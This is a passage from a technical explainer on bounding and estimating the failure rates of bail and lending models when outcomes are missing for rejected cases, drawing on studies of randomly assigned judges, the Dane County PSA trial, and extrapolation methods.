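The lower limit comes from Baker's records, because Baker released more people who failed, and the upper limit comes from Adams's, because Adams released more people who behaved. The combined range is 14 points wide, compared with 15 for Baker alone and 20 for Adams alone.

The range can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because every rate from 0.08 to 0.22 is consistent with all the numbers in the table. If the true rate is 0.08, Baker released everyone among the model's choices who would fail, and Adams released a quarter of such people. If it is 0.22, Adams released everyone among the model's choices who would not fail, and Baker released nearly all such people.

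D'Amour explains why an analyst can't count only the people whom neither judge would release as unknown. Each defendant appeared before only one judge, so the overlap between the two judges' choices is unknown. In this example, the people whom the model would release but neither judge would could make up anywhere from 0% to 14% of the caseload, so the bounds have to allow for 14%.

The limits from different judges can also contradict each other. If known failures made up 0.25 of the model's choices in a third judge's records, that judge's lower limit would exceed Adams's upper limit of 0.22. If the gap were too large to be due to chance, either the judges received different kinds of defendants or defendants behaved differently depending on who released them.

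### When pooling helps

Combining the records narrowed the range because Adams and Baker rank people differently. Among the people the model would accept, Baker released more (65% of the caseload) than Adams (60%). But Adams released more people who behaved, so Adams must have released some whom Baker would have jailed.

That is impossible under shared ranking. The most lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter colleague would, so that judge has at least as many known failures and successes as anyone else and supplies both limits. Suppose Baker had released everyone whom Adams would release and another 5% of the caseload, made up of 3% who behaved and 2% who failed. Baker's known successes would be 0.61 and the known failures 0.04, giving a range of 0.04 to 0.19. Adams's range of 0.02 to 0.22 contains this range, so Adams's records don't narrow it.

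A court can satisfy shared ranking for each type of case and still have no single most lenient judge. Suppose half of a court's defendants face drug charges and half face violent charges, and the model would release 80 of every 100 in each group. Judge Cole is more lenient in drug cases, and Judge Diaz is more lenient in violent cases. The table shows what happened to the 80 in each judge's caseload.

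| Charge | Cole released: behaved, failed | Diaz released: behaved, failed | Model's failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 70, 8 | 49, 3 | 8 to 10 |
| Violence | 48, 2 | 66, 8 | 8 to 14 |

Averaging the last column gives a failure rate between 8% and 12%. An analyst who ignored the charge would get 5% to 21% from Cole's records and 5.5% to 22.5% from Diaz's, which combine to 5.5% to 21%. Separating the cases by charge reduces the width from 15.5 points to 4, because the analyst can use Cole's records for drug cases and Diaz's for violence cases. This works only for features recorded in the file. If Cole and Diaz differed over how defendants behaved in court, the analyst could not separate the cases by that behavior because the file doesn't record it.

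With unlimited data, finer groups never widen the range. With real data, finer groups leave few cases per judge in each group, and the method is sensitive to noise because it uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit from any judge. For example, suppose there are fifty identical judges with 200 cases each. In the long run, 5% of each caseload would be known failures among the model's choices and 58% would be known successes. If the model accepts 80% of cases, the correct range is 5% to 22%. By chance, some judges will show more failures and others more successes. The highest lower limit will typically be almost 9% and the lowest upper limit about 14%, so the estimated range would exclude a true failure rate of 18%.

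The same chance variation that makes one judge look unusually lenient affects both ends of the range. As before, it helps to choose the judges using one half of the data and calculate their limits using the other.

### A trial with the same judge in both groups

A court's usual way of assigning cases may be only approximately random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. At bail hearings, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in about half of the 1,891 first-arrest cases analyzed. The two decision-makers being compared are therefore the same judge with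 and without the recommendation.

Accepting a case here means granting a signature bond, and Y is what the defendant would do if released on one. Some defendants given cash bail pay it and avoid jail.

The trial identifies exactly how much the advice changes the total loss from the judge's mistakes, because the court recorded acceptance and failure rates with and without the advice. This requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might change their behavior.

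No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so the PSA's failure rate can only be bounded. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the resulting limits on cost. In terms of acceptance and failure rates, these formulas amount to the cost comparison used for two judges, with the lower and upper limits on the model's failure rate in place of the unknown rate. The resulting range is 1 + c times as wide as the range for the failure rate, where c is again the cost of treating a harmless defendant too harshly, relative to the cost of a failure.

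For Adams and Baker, the width is 0.14(1 + c). It would be 0.15(1 + c) if the analyst followed contraction and compared the model only with Baker, the more lenient judge. D'Amour makes this comparison for a permissive but imprecise lending policy and a strict but precise one, and concludes that combining two human systems gives tighter bounds than using the more permissive one alone. When the two systems share a ranking, though, both approaches give the same bounds.

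The Dane County counts show another weakness of choosing by overall leniency.

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail (ambiguous) | 89 | 70 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge granted signature bonds to 74.8% of defendants when deciding without the PSA and 74.4% when deciding with it. Contraction would therefore treat the judge without the PSA as the more lenient decision-maker, though the difference is negligible. But 9.4% of the cases decided without the PSA are ambiguous, compared with 7.4% of those decided with it, where the judge agreed with the PSA more often.

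### What the trial found

The PSA's advice did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. When both are weighted equally, the share of mistaken decisions was about the same with and without the advice. The differences in each kind of mistake were not statistically significant, either overall or by race or sex.

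Following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For new crimes of any kind, the PSA's total share of mistakes was clearly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants, but the comparison was uncertain for the whole sample. For new violent crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's share was clearly higher overall. The bounds were narrow enough to support these conclusions without any assumption about how defendants on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

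The counts for the judge without advice show how such a conclusion is possible. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad and, in the PSA's favor, that all 89 ambiguous defendants would have behaved. Replacing the judge with the PSA then avoids 89 needless demands for cash. But it also imposes cash bail on 195 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds. If x of them failed, the PSA prevents x failures and makes 195 − x new mistakes. It comes out ahead only if

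x + 89 > 195 − x, or x > 53.

More than 27% of the 195 must therefore have failed, and the court has their outcomes on record. If needless cash bail is worse than a failure, the PSA needs a larger x. At c = 1.78, it needs 68 failures out of 195, or 35%. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also use the recorded features and allow for sampling error, find that the judge is preferable whenever c is at least 1.78. Below that value, their test is inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any value they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

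This result is compatible with the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. Their algorithm released the same share of people as the judges, but the PSA would have set cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the Dane County judge set it for about 25%. Some of the PSA's extra mistakes come from this stricter cut-off, which a court could change without altering how the tool ranks people. The PSA is also much simpler than the New York algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its point values appear to be logistic regression coefficients rounded to whole numbers.

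The same trial can test models built later, since they can be run on the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail in every group of defendants they examined. Its failure rate on signature bonds was generally not distinguishable from the judge's.

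The bounds can also help in deciding when to follow a tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for types of defendant for whom following the PSA would reduce mistakes even if the missing outcomes were as unfavorable to the PSA as possible. Only defendants with a warning of violence and fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime qualified. Following the PSA for them and the judge for everyone else lowered the worst-case share of mistakes by just 0.4 percentage points.

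These interim results cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, all from one county. The definition of a mistake is also limited because it considers only what a defendant would do on a signature bond. If a defendant would commit a crime even after paying cash bail, requiring cash bail still counts as the correct decision, although it would not prevent the crime.

### Bounds for each kind of file

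So far the bounds concern a finished model. Chen and colleagues use the same idea to train one. For each kind of file x, they bound the risk P(Y = 1 | X = x) by comparing decision-makers who handled such cases:

lower limit = the highest value, across decision-makers, of (share accepted who failed) + a × (share rejected),

upper limit = the lowest value, across decision-makers, of (share accepted who failed) + b × (share rejected).

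Here a and b are the lowest and highest risks that anyone with this file could have, whatever the decision-maker saw in person. An analyst with no opinion sets them to 0 and 1, as Chen and colleagues do in their experiments. Suppose a judge released 90 of 100 people with the same file, and 12 of those released failed. With a = 0 and b = 1, the risk of the whole group is between 12% and 22%. If the analyst is confident that nobody with this file has a risk below 5% or above 60%, the range narrows to 12.5% to 18%.

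Chen and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp. For any risk inside the range, they construct a population that has that risk and would have produced the same records. Averaging the limits over the files that a model accepts gives the bounds on its failure rate, as it does for Cole and Diaz.

In training, it is hard to know what to predict when the range includes 50%. If people with a particular file have a risk between 30% and 80%, and the aim is to make as few wrong predictions as possible, either prediction could be the wrong one. Predicting that they will not fail does worst if the risk is 80%, where it produces 80 errors per 100 people instead of 20, an excess of 60. Predicting that they will fail does worst if the risk is 30%, where it produces 70 errors instead of 30, an excess of 40. The cautious choice is to predict failure, because its largest possible excess is smaller by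 20 errors per 100.

The training method turns these comparisons into an ordinary learning problem. It estimates the limits on one part of the data, then gives each case in another part an artificial label and a weight. The label is the prediction with the smaller worst-case excess, and the weight is the difference between the two predictions' worst-case excesses. A case with a range of 30% to 80% gets the label "failure" and a weight of 0.20. A case with a range of 12% to 22% gets the label "success" and a weight of 0.76, because the evidence is much more one-sided. Standard software can train a model on these labels and weights. The method also uses the rejected cases, unlike training on accepted cases alone, because the number of rejected cases affects the limits.

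To test it, Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home-loan records in which every outcome was known. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of rejected applications. The officers' decisions depended on a risk score in the file and an artificial unobservable, the part of the repayment outcome that the recorded features didn't predict. Chen and colleagues varied how much the unobservable influenced these decisions.

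The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times and measured accuracy on a separate 30% of the records, with all outcomes visible. Reweighting the accepted cases on recorded features did about as well as training on them without correction. Training on the bounds did better, and its advantage grew as the unobserved variable gained influence. Training on the bounds also outperformed an exact formula that Chen and colleagues derive under a stronger assumption, even in simulations where that assumption was true. The exact formula divides one estimated quantity by another, so a small error in the denominator can change the result greatly.

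Chen and colleagues also compared the bounds with the exact formula in a simulation with three possible outcomes instead of two. When the formula's assumption held, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 60.7% for the bounds and 60.1% for the formula. They then added random noise to the estimates behind both methods. In a version where the assumption failed, the bounds were 53.3% accurate under the heaviest noise and the formula was 43.9% accurate.

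This is good evidence that the bounds are useful for training. It is weaker evidence on whether they are narrow enough to evaluate a particular lending model, because the experiments measured the accuracy of predictions, not the width of the range for the failure rate. The simulated officers also received applications at random and followed rules the researchers wrote, which may not be true of real officers.

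### Limiting the difference between accepted and rejected cases

Worst-case bounds allow every rejected person to fail, or none of them. Often neither is plausible. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst rule out such extremes by limiting how much accepted and rejected people with the same file may differ. Their starting point is

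P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X) + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X),

where δ(X) is the risk of the rejected minus the risk of the accepted. Setting δ to zero means that the two groups are equally risky, which is what reweighting and imputation assume. Leaving δ unrestricted gives the worst-case bounds. Anything in between gives a range of intermediate width, and the failure rate is one of many measures for which Rambachan and colleagues derive the limits.

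One option is to assume that rejected people are at most Γ times as risky as accepted people. In the running example, q released 670 of the people the model would release, and 50 of them (7.5%) failed. The model would also release 30 people whom q jailed. If those 30 are at least as risky as the 670 but at most three times as risky, between 2 and 7 of them would fail. The model's failure rate is then between 5.2% and 5.7%, compared with 5.0% to 8.0% without the assumption.

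An analyst can also calculate how large Γ must be before a conclusion changes. In that example, the model does as badly as the human judge only if 22 of the 30 would fail, which would make them almost ten times as risky as the 670. Someone who finds that implausible can accept that the model is better without choosing an exact Γ. Kleinberg and colleagues did a similar analysis for the jailed defendants in New York.

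The narrower range can miss the true failure rate if the assumed limit is too low. In the earlier example of a thousand defendants with identical files, a strict judge released the 500 with a 10% risk and jailed the 500 with a 40% risk. An analyst who assumed that the jailed half were at most twice as risky as the released half would put the overall risk between 10% and 15%, when it was 25%. The strict judge's records would not reveal the mistake. A lenient colleague's records could, because they would include failures among people with the warning sign, but they can't justify a value of Γ for people whom every judge jails.

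A second outcome that is known for everyone can provide a limit based on some evidence. A bank that refused someone a mortgage may still know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy if it matches the true outcome equally often for accepted and rejected applicants with the same file. Suppose card default and mortgage default agree for 95% of the accepted, and 20% of the rejected defaulted on their cards. The two outcomes then disagree for 5% of the rejected. The share of the rejected who would have defaulted on a mortgage is between 15%, if all of that 5% defaulted only on their cards, and 25%, if all of them would have defaulted only on the mortgage. Without the proxy, the range would be 0% to 100%.

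The assumption can fail if being refused a mortgage changes how people handle their cards, or if the bank turned applicants down for reasons that affect a mortgage but not a card.

The same framework covers randomly assigned decision-makers, whose records bound δ in the same way that Adams's and Baker's records bounded the failure rate. Rambachan and colleagues note that, in this framework, contraction gives a single point from the range of failure rates compatible with the data.

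Rambachan and colleagues applied the framework to personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Repayment was unknown for people the bank refused and for people who declined its offer, so the missing outcomes reflect decisions by both the bank and the applicants. The researchers built several risk scores under different limits on δ. The scores differed considerably in which applicants they rated low-risk and high-risk, enough to affect who would get a loan.

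Rambachan and colleagues also examined an existing credit score. Assuming δ is zero, the score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. That gap depends on the missing outcomes, so they calculated how far accepted and rejected applicants would have to differ for it to disappear. A bank or regulator can then judge whether a difference of that size is realistic. The calculation can't establish the actual difference, so it doesn't settle whether the score is less accurate for poorer applicants.

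### Comparing two rules on the same missing cases

The difference between two models' error rates can be known quite precisely even when each rate could lie anywhere in a wide range. Liu and colleagues use this in their work on algorithmic frontiers. They ask whether an institution could replace its current rule with one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. This matters legally in the United States, where an employer's selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative with less discriminatory impact would serve the employer equally well.

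Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people have no recorded outcome. Each rule's error rate can then be anywhere in a 20-point range, and the two ranges may overlap almost completely. But when the rules make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the people they disagree about. Suppose they disagree about 100 of the 1,000, and that among the 80 of these with recorded outcomes, the new rule was right about 55 and the old rule about 25. If the old rule was right about all 20 people without outcomes, the new rule still makes 10 fewer mistakes. If the new rule was right about all 20, it makes 50 fewer. Its error rate is therefore between 1 and 5 points lower, whatever the missing outcomes are.

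Liu and colleagues generalize the worst case in this example. They fill in each missing outcome with whatever would make the current rule correct, which is the hardest case for a new rule. If the new rule is still more accurate than the current one for both groups, it is more accurate under every other way of filling in the outcomes. They measure fairness by how similar the two groups' acceptance rates are, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes.

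The "frontier" consists of the combinations of accuracy and fairness that no rule can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. Liu and colleagues derive a test of whether the current rule could be on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, their method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Among all rules at least as fair as the current one, the replacement has the largest improvement that can be guaranteed for both groups. Previously, an analyst might have found a better rule for each possible set of outcomes without finding one that was better for all of them.

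Likewise, if two models have equal acceptance rates, the difference between their failure rates depends only on the people whom just one of them would accept. An analyst choosing between them needs to account only for missing outcomes in that group, even if neither model's failure rate is known precisely.

The guarantee requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing, but it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and only when both kinds of mistake count equally. Liu and colleagues don't use differences between decision-makers, which could narrow the possibilities further where cases are assigned at random. They are still preparing software and applications to real data, so it is unclear how often an institution's current rule would fail the test. Their theorem also requires some recorded successes and some recorded failures for every kind of file, which excludes any type of defendant whom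 no judge releases.

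## Extrapolating to a decision-maker who accepts everyone

If cases are assigned at random, the failure rate of a decision-maker who accepted every case would reveal P(Y = 1), the share of all cases that would fail if accepted. Few courts or banks have such a person, but many have people who accept 60%, 75% and 90% of cases. An analyst can plot each decision-maker's failure rate against their acceptance rate, fit a line or curve, and extend it to 100% acceptance to estimate P(Y = 1).

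Extrapolation gives a single number rather than worst-case bounds. It can also evaluate a model that would accept more cases than the most lenient decision-maker does, which contraction can't do. But the analyst has to make an assumption about people whom hardly any decision-maker accepted.

### Two judges and four answers

Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to two judges. The strict judge releases 60% and has a failure rate of 6%. The lenient judge releases 90% and has a failure rate of 12%. The failure rate therefore rises by 6 points over 30 points of releases, or 0.2 points for each point. Extending this straight line to a judge who releases everyone adds another 2 points, giving an estimated failure rate of 14%.

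Many studies instead plot the share of released defendants who fail, which is 6/60 = 10% for the strict judge and 12/90 = 13.3% for the lenient one. The two measures are equal when everyone is released, but a straight line in one measure becomes a curve in the other. The straight line through 10% and 13.3% reaches 14.4% at a 100% release rate.

A formula from Chen and colleagues, the covariance ratio, gives 20% from the same records. The worst-case range runs from 12% to 22%.

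| Method | Share of all defendants who would fail | Implied failure rate of the last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through failure rates | 14% | 20% |
| Straight line through rates among the released | 14.4% | 24% |
| Covariance ratio | 20% | 80% |
| Worst-case bounds | 12% to 22% | 0% to 100% |

Out of every 100 people, the lenient judge releases 90, and all four methods count 12 failures among them. The methods differ only in how many failures they add for the other 10.

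The first line gives those 10 people the same risk as the 30 additional people the more lenient judge releases. If the judges share a ranking, these 30 are the people whom only the more lenient judge releases, and their failure rate is 20%, twice the rate among the people both judges release. If the judges can also recognize risk, the last 10 are probably even more likely to fail, so 14% would be too low.

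Expressed as a failure rate, the second line is the curve F(p) = 0.033p + 0.111p², where p is the acceptance rate, and each additional release is riskier than the one before. The curve correctly gives no failures at p = 0, whereas the first line gives −6%. But a sensible shape at low acceptance rates is weak evidence about the shape near 100%. Even with a hundred judges, an analyst can check the curve only over the range of their acceptance rates.

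### Scoring a model by extrapolation

To estimate a model's failure rate, the analyst counts only failures among the cases the model would accept. Suppose the model would accept 80 of every 100 defendants. The strict judge released 56 of those 80, and 5 failed. The lenient judge released 76, and 8 failed. The 20 additional releases brought 3 more failures, or 0.15 each. At that rate, releasing the remaining 4 would add 0.6 failures, for an estimated total of 8.6 per 100 defendants, or 8.6%. The worst-case range is 8% if none of those 4 would fail to 12% if all of them would.

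The line extends less far here than it did for the whole caseload, because the lenient judge released 95% of the people the model would accept but only 90% of all defendants. The shape of the curve matters less when lenient judges agree more closely with the model about who is safe.

### The covariance ratio

The formula starts with people who have the same file, so X is fixed. Let r(U) be the risk of a person with unobservables U, and let a(U) be the chance that a particular judge releases that person. Random assignment gives every judge the same mix of U. Once X and U are known, the decision contains no further information about the outcome. For each judge, therefore,

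acceptance rate = E[a(U)],

failure rate = E[a(U) · r(U)].

Let Δ(U) be the lenient judge's chance of releasing such a person minus the strict judge's. Subtracting one judge's rates from the other's gives

difference in acceptance rates = E[Δ(U)],

difference in failure rates = E[Δ(U) · r(U)] = E[Δ(U)] · E[r(U)] + Cov(Δ(U), r(U)).

E[r(U)] is the unknown risk of everyone with this file, P(Y = 1 | X). Dividing the second difference by the first gives

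ratio = P(Y = 1 | X) + Cov(Δ(U), r(U)) / E[Δ(U)].

If the covariance is zero, the ratio equals the risk of the whole group. In the example, it is 6/30 = 20%.

Chen and colleagues extend this to any number of decision-makers:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, J | X) / Cov(D, J | X),

where DY is 1 for a recorded failure and 0 otherwise. J has to be a number here. If the analyst uses each judge's acceptance rate as that number, the formula gives the slope of the line through the judges' failure rates. To score a model, the analyst averages the estimated risks over all files, counting zero for those the model rejects.

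The formula is correct exactly when

Cov( Cov(D, J | X, U), P(Y = 1 | X, U) | X ) = 0.

For a person with given unobservables, the inner covariance measures how much the decision depends on who makes it. The condition requires this dependence to be unrelated to risk. Informally, the contested cases must be as risky on average as all cases with the same file.

The first line and the covariance ratio both use the slope of 0.2 as a failure risk, but the line applies it only to the last 10 people, while the ratio applies it to all 100 and so gives 20 failures. Only 12 of the first 90 people fail, so 8 of the last 10 would have to fail to reach that total.

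### When the ratio is right

Chen and colleagues give three examples in which the condition holds. In the first, the file contains everything that helps predict the outcome. In the second, the unrecorded facts that influence decisions are independent of the unrecorded facts that influence outcomes, as when judges respond to politeness and politeness is unrelated to risk. In these two examples, released and jailed people with the same file are equally risky, so reweighting would also work as long as judges release some people with every kind of file. Neither example fits the two judges if all their defendants have the same file, because the people each judge releases would then fail at the same rate, whereas the actual rates are 10% and 13.3%.

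In the third example, unobservables can affect both decisions and risk, but every decision-maker must respond to them in the same additive way:

P(D = 1 | X, U, J = j) = g_j(X) + q(U).

Moving from a strict judge to a lenient one then raises everyone's chance of release by the same number of percentage points. The following court fits this description and produces the two judges' records.

| | Share of defendants | Risk | Strict judge releases | Lenient judge releases |
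|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 80% | 5% | 70% | 100% |
| Warning sign | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Everyone's chance of release is 30 percentage points higher with the lenient judge. Of every 100 people, the strict judge releases 56 without the warning sign and 4 with it, and 2.8 + 3.2 = 6 of these 60 fail. The lenient judge releases 80 without the sign and 10 with it, and 4 + 8 = 12 of these 90 fail. If the court released everyone, 4 + 16 = 20 would fail, which matches the estimate from the ratio. The 10 people whom the lenient judge jails all show the warning sign, so 80% of them would fail.

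This pattern is fragile. The lenient judge already releases everyone without the sign, so a third judge who releases 95% of defendants cannot also raise everyone's chance of release by 5 points. A judge who releases everybody does not fit the pattern if unobservables affect any other judge's decisions.

The error can be large. In the earlier court example, one judge jailed everyone with an unrecorded warning sign and a colleague released everyone. The covariance ratio there is 40%, which is the risk of the contested defendants, all of whom show the sign. The risk of the whole group is 25%, according to the colleague's records.

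Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many practical uses because it limits how unobserved factors may affect decisions, outcomes or both. They also show that random assignment and the other requirements for an instrument are not enough to determine a single number, so they use bounds. The bounds can sometimes reveal a wrong ratio, because an assumption must be false if the result falls outside the worst-case range, such as 40% in a court where the risk must be 25%. A result inside the range could still be wrong, since the two judges' records would look the same if the last 10 people had a 20% risk, and the true answer would then be 14%.

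### Racial discrimination in a bail algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolated across judges to test whether a bail algorithm treats white and Black defendants who would behave alike the same way. They used 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, decided by 268 judges with at least 100 cases each. A failure was a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm, modeled on the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, did not use race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released.

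The test needs to separate defendants who would fail from those who would not, including the ones in jail. Arnold and colleagues show that the analyst does not have to do this person by person. For each race, two unknown averages are enough: the share of defendants who would fail, P(Y = 1), and the model's failure rate, P(A = 1, Y = 1). From these and the model's acceptance rate,

share released among people who would fail = P(A = 1, Y = 1) / P(Y = 1),

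share released among people who would behave = [P(A = 1) − P(A = 1, Y = 1)] / [1 − P(Y = 1)].

The measure of discrimination is the average of the racial gaps in these two shares, weighted by how many defendants would fail and how many would not.

A judge who released nearly everyone, whom the researchers call "supremely lenient", would reveal all of the unknown averages. They had no such judge, so for each judge and race they calculated the share of released defendants who failed and the share who failed and whom the model would have released. They adjusted both rates for court and time, plotted them against the judge's release rate, and extended the fitted curves to a release rate of 100%. They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear fit, which gives the most weight to judges with release rates near 100%.

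| Estimate at 100% release | Straight line | Quadratic | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants who would fail | 33.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| Black defendants who would fail | 40.0% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Model's failure rate, white defendants | 20.7% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Model's failure rate, Black defendants | 20.2% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

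By the local linear estimate, the algorithm would release white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than the rate for Black defendants who would behave the same way. The overall gap in its recommended release rates was 10.4 points, so differences in behavior explain only about a quarter of it. The results were similar for a simpler model based on the inputs to the Public Safety Assessment, with a gap of 6.7 points between defendants who would behave the same way and 9.1 points overall.

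The discrimination estimate hardly changes with the choice of curve, but the averages used to compute it do. The model's failure rate for Black defendants is a third higher with the local linear fit than with the quadratic. Among people who would fail, the racial gap in recommended releases is 11 points with the straight line, 16 with the local linear fit and 27 with the quadratic.

These differences largely cancel in the combined measure. If the extrapolation makes the model's failure rate for Black defendants too low, it understates how many of the people the model releases would fail and overstates how many would not. After weighting, the two errors are nearly equal and opposite. They do not cancel in the estimate of the failure rate itself.

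The choice of curve matters because the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. In the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used the same city and period, the most lenient fifth of judges released only 82.9% of defendants. Depending on the curve, combining the extrapolated risks with the records of released defendants implies that about 49% to 61% of jailed white defendants and 54% to 67% of jailed Black defendants would have failed. The published standard errors do not include this uncertainty, because each is calculated as if its curve had the right shape. They are also about three times as large for the quadratic's estimates of risk as for the straight line's, because a more flexible curve is estimated less precisely beyond the data.

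The missing outcomes made less difference to the measured discrimination. Using released defendants alone, Arnold and colleagues obtained an estimate only 1.2 points lower.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later used the same kind of extrapolation to train a model (*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2024). A linear risk score needs only averages and correlations, so they extrapolated the average outcome and its correlation with race and with each input. They also removed the part of each input that differed by race among people with the same outcome. The new model eliminated a gap of 2.5 points between the average risk scores of Black and white defendants who would behave alike, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's. They confirm that New York has no supremely lenient judge, so these gains also depend on extrapolated outcomes.

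### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used extrapolation to study whether judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding on bail. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended jailing.

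A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because of a preference for releasing more or fewer people. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score. The algorithm would release everyone at or below it.
2. For each judge, calculate the release rate among these defendants and the share of those released who failed, adjusted for shift and time.
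3. Fit a straight line through the 62 judges' results, giving more weight to precise ones, and read it at 100%. This estimates the risk of everyone the algorithm would release.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs, covering release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and join the results to form a curve.
5. Compare each judge's failures among released defendants with the height of the curve at the judge's overall release rate.

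The judge and the algorithm release equal shares of defendants in step 5, so whichever has fewer failures among those released also has the lower failure rate among all cases. The estimated risk is 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommends releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The first estimate needs less extrapolation because judges released 88% of the recommended group, compared with 83% of all defendants.

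Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the failure rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 2 additional failures per 100 cases. The Dane County trial's results were less favorable to its algorithm, perhaps partly because that comparison did not hold the release rate fixed.

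### How much depends on the fitted line

The study also reports that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, and it depends directly on the extrapolated risk of all defendants.

Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released failed, which is 13.2 failures. The straight-line fit predicts 14.7 failures if all 100 were released. The 17 jailed defendants would therefore add 1.5 failures, so about 9% of them would fail, a lower rate than among those released. The local linear fit predicts 13.5 failures in total, which implies that about 2% of the jailed defendants would fail.

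It would be surprising if judges had jailed such a harmless group. Sampling error may explain the result, because the standard errors of the two totals are 1.0 and 1.3 points. If jailed defendants were as risky as released ones, the total would be 15.9, which is within the 95% confidence intervals of both estimates.

The researchers observe that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who fail. By the same arithmetic, that rate would drop from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the number of failures per 100 cases would rise from 13.2 to 14.7.

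The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and applied worst-case bounds to the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The bounds are narrow because, at the lower cut-offs, at least one judge generally released everyone. Simple bounds that ignore the random assignment of judges put the share of judges who did worse between 0% and 98%.

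The 90% figure also depends on a correction for noise. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was substantially lower, because chance makes some weak judges look good. The correction assumes that judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a normal distribution, though a more flexible method gave 92%. Judges' other priorities do not seem to explain the result. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted failures by their estimated social cost, and at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined. When they used a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% of judges did worse than it.

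### Skill and leniency

The fitted line does not require judges to share one ranking of defendants, and the judges in this court probably don't. Judges with similar release rates had very different results. Failures among released defendants also did not increase with the release rate, although they should have if all judges followed one ranking that tracked risk.

Differences in skill seem to persist. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge predicted from the first half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm was on average 0.69 points worse in the second. They then divided judges into a stronger and a weaker group, which used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. But the stronger judges did better than a model that predicted their decisions from those inputs, which suggests that they had useful private information, while the weaker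 judges did worse. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

Judges' skill distorts the extrapolation if it varies with their leniency. If the most lenient judges were also the best at recognizing risk, the defendants they released would fail less often than those released by equally lenient judges of average skill. The fitted line would then be too flat, and its value at a 100% release rate would be too low. Angelova and colleagues found more skilled judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which makes this distortion less likely in their data. An analyst who extrapolates in another court would need to check again whether skill varies with leniency, which is difficult because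 measuring a judge's skill at a given release rate requires an estimate of the missing outcomes.

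## Imputing or collecting the missing outcomes

Extrapolation estimates an average risk for the people whom judges jailed. Imputation gives each of them a separate risk, which an analyst can then add up for any group. To estimate a model's failure rate, the analyst needs imputed risks only for the ambiguous cases:

estimated failure rate = (recorded failures among cases that both the human and the model accept + sum of the imputed risks of the ambiguous cases) / N.

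In the running example, N is 1,000, there are 50 recorded failures, and the model would release 30 people whom q jailed. If each of the 30 has a 20% risk of failure, the estimated failure rate is 5.6%. If each has a 60% risk, it is 6.8%. The methods below get that risk from different sources. A court or lender can also accept some of the doubtful cases and observe what happens.

### Imputing from the file

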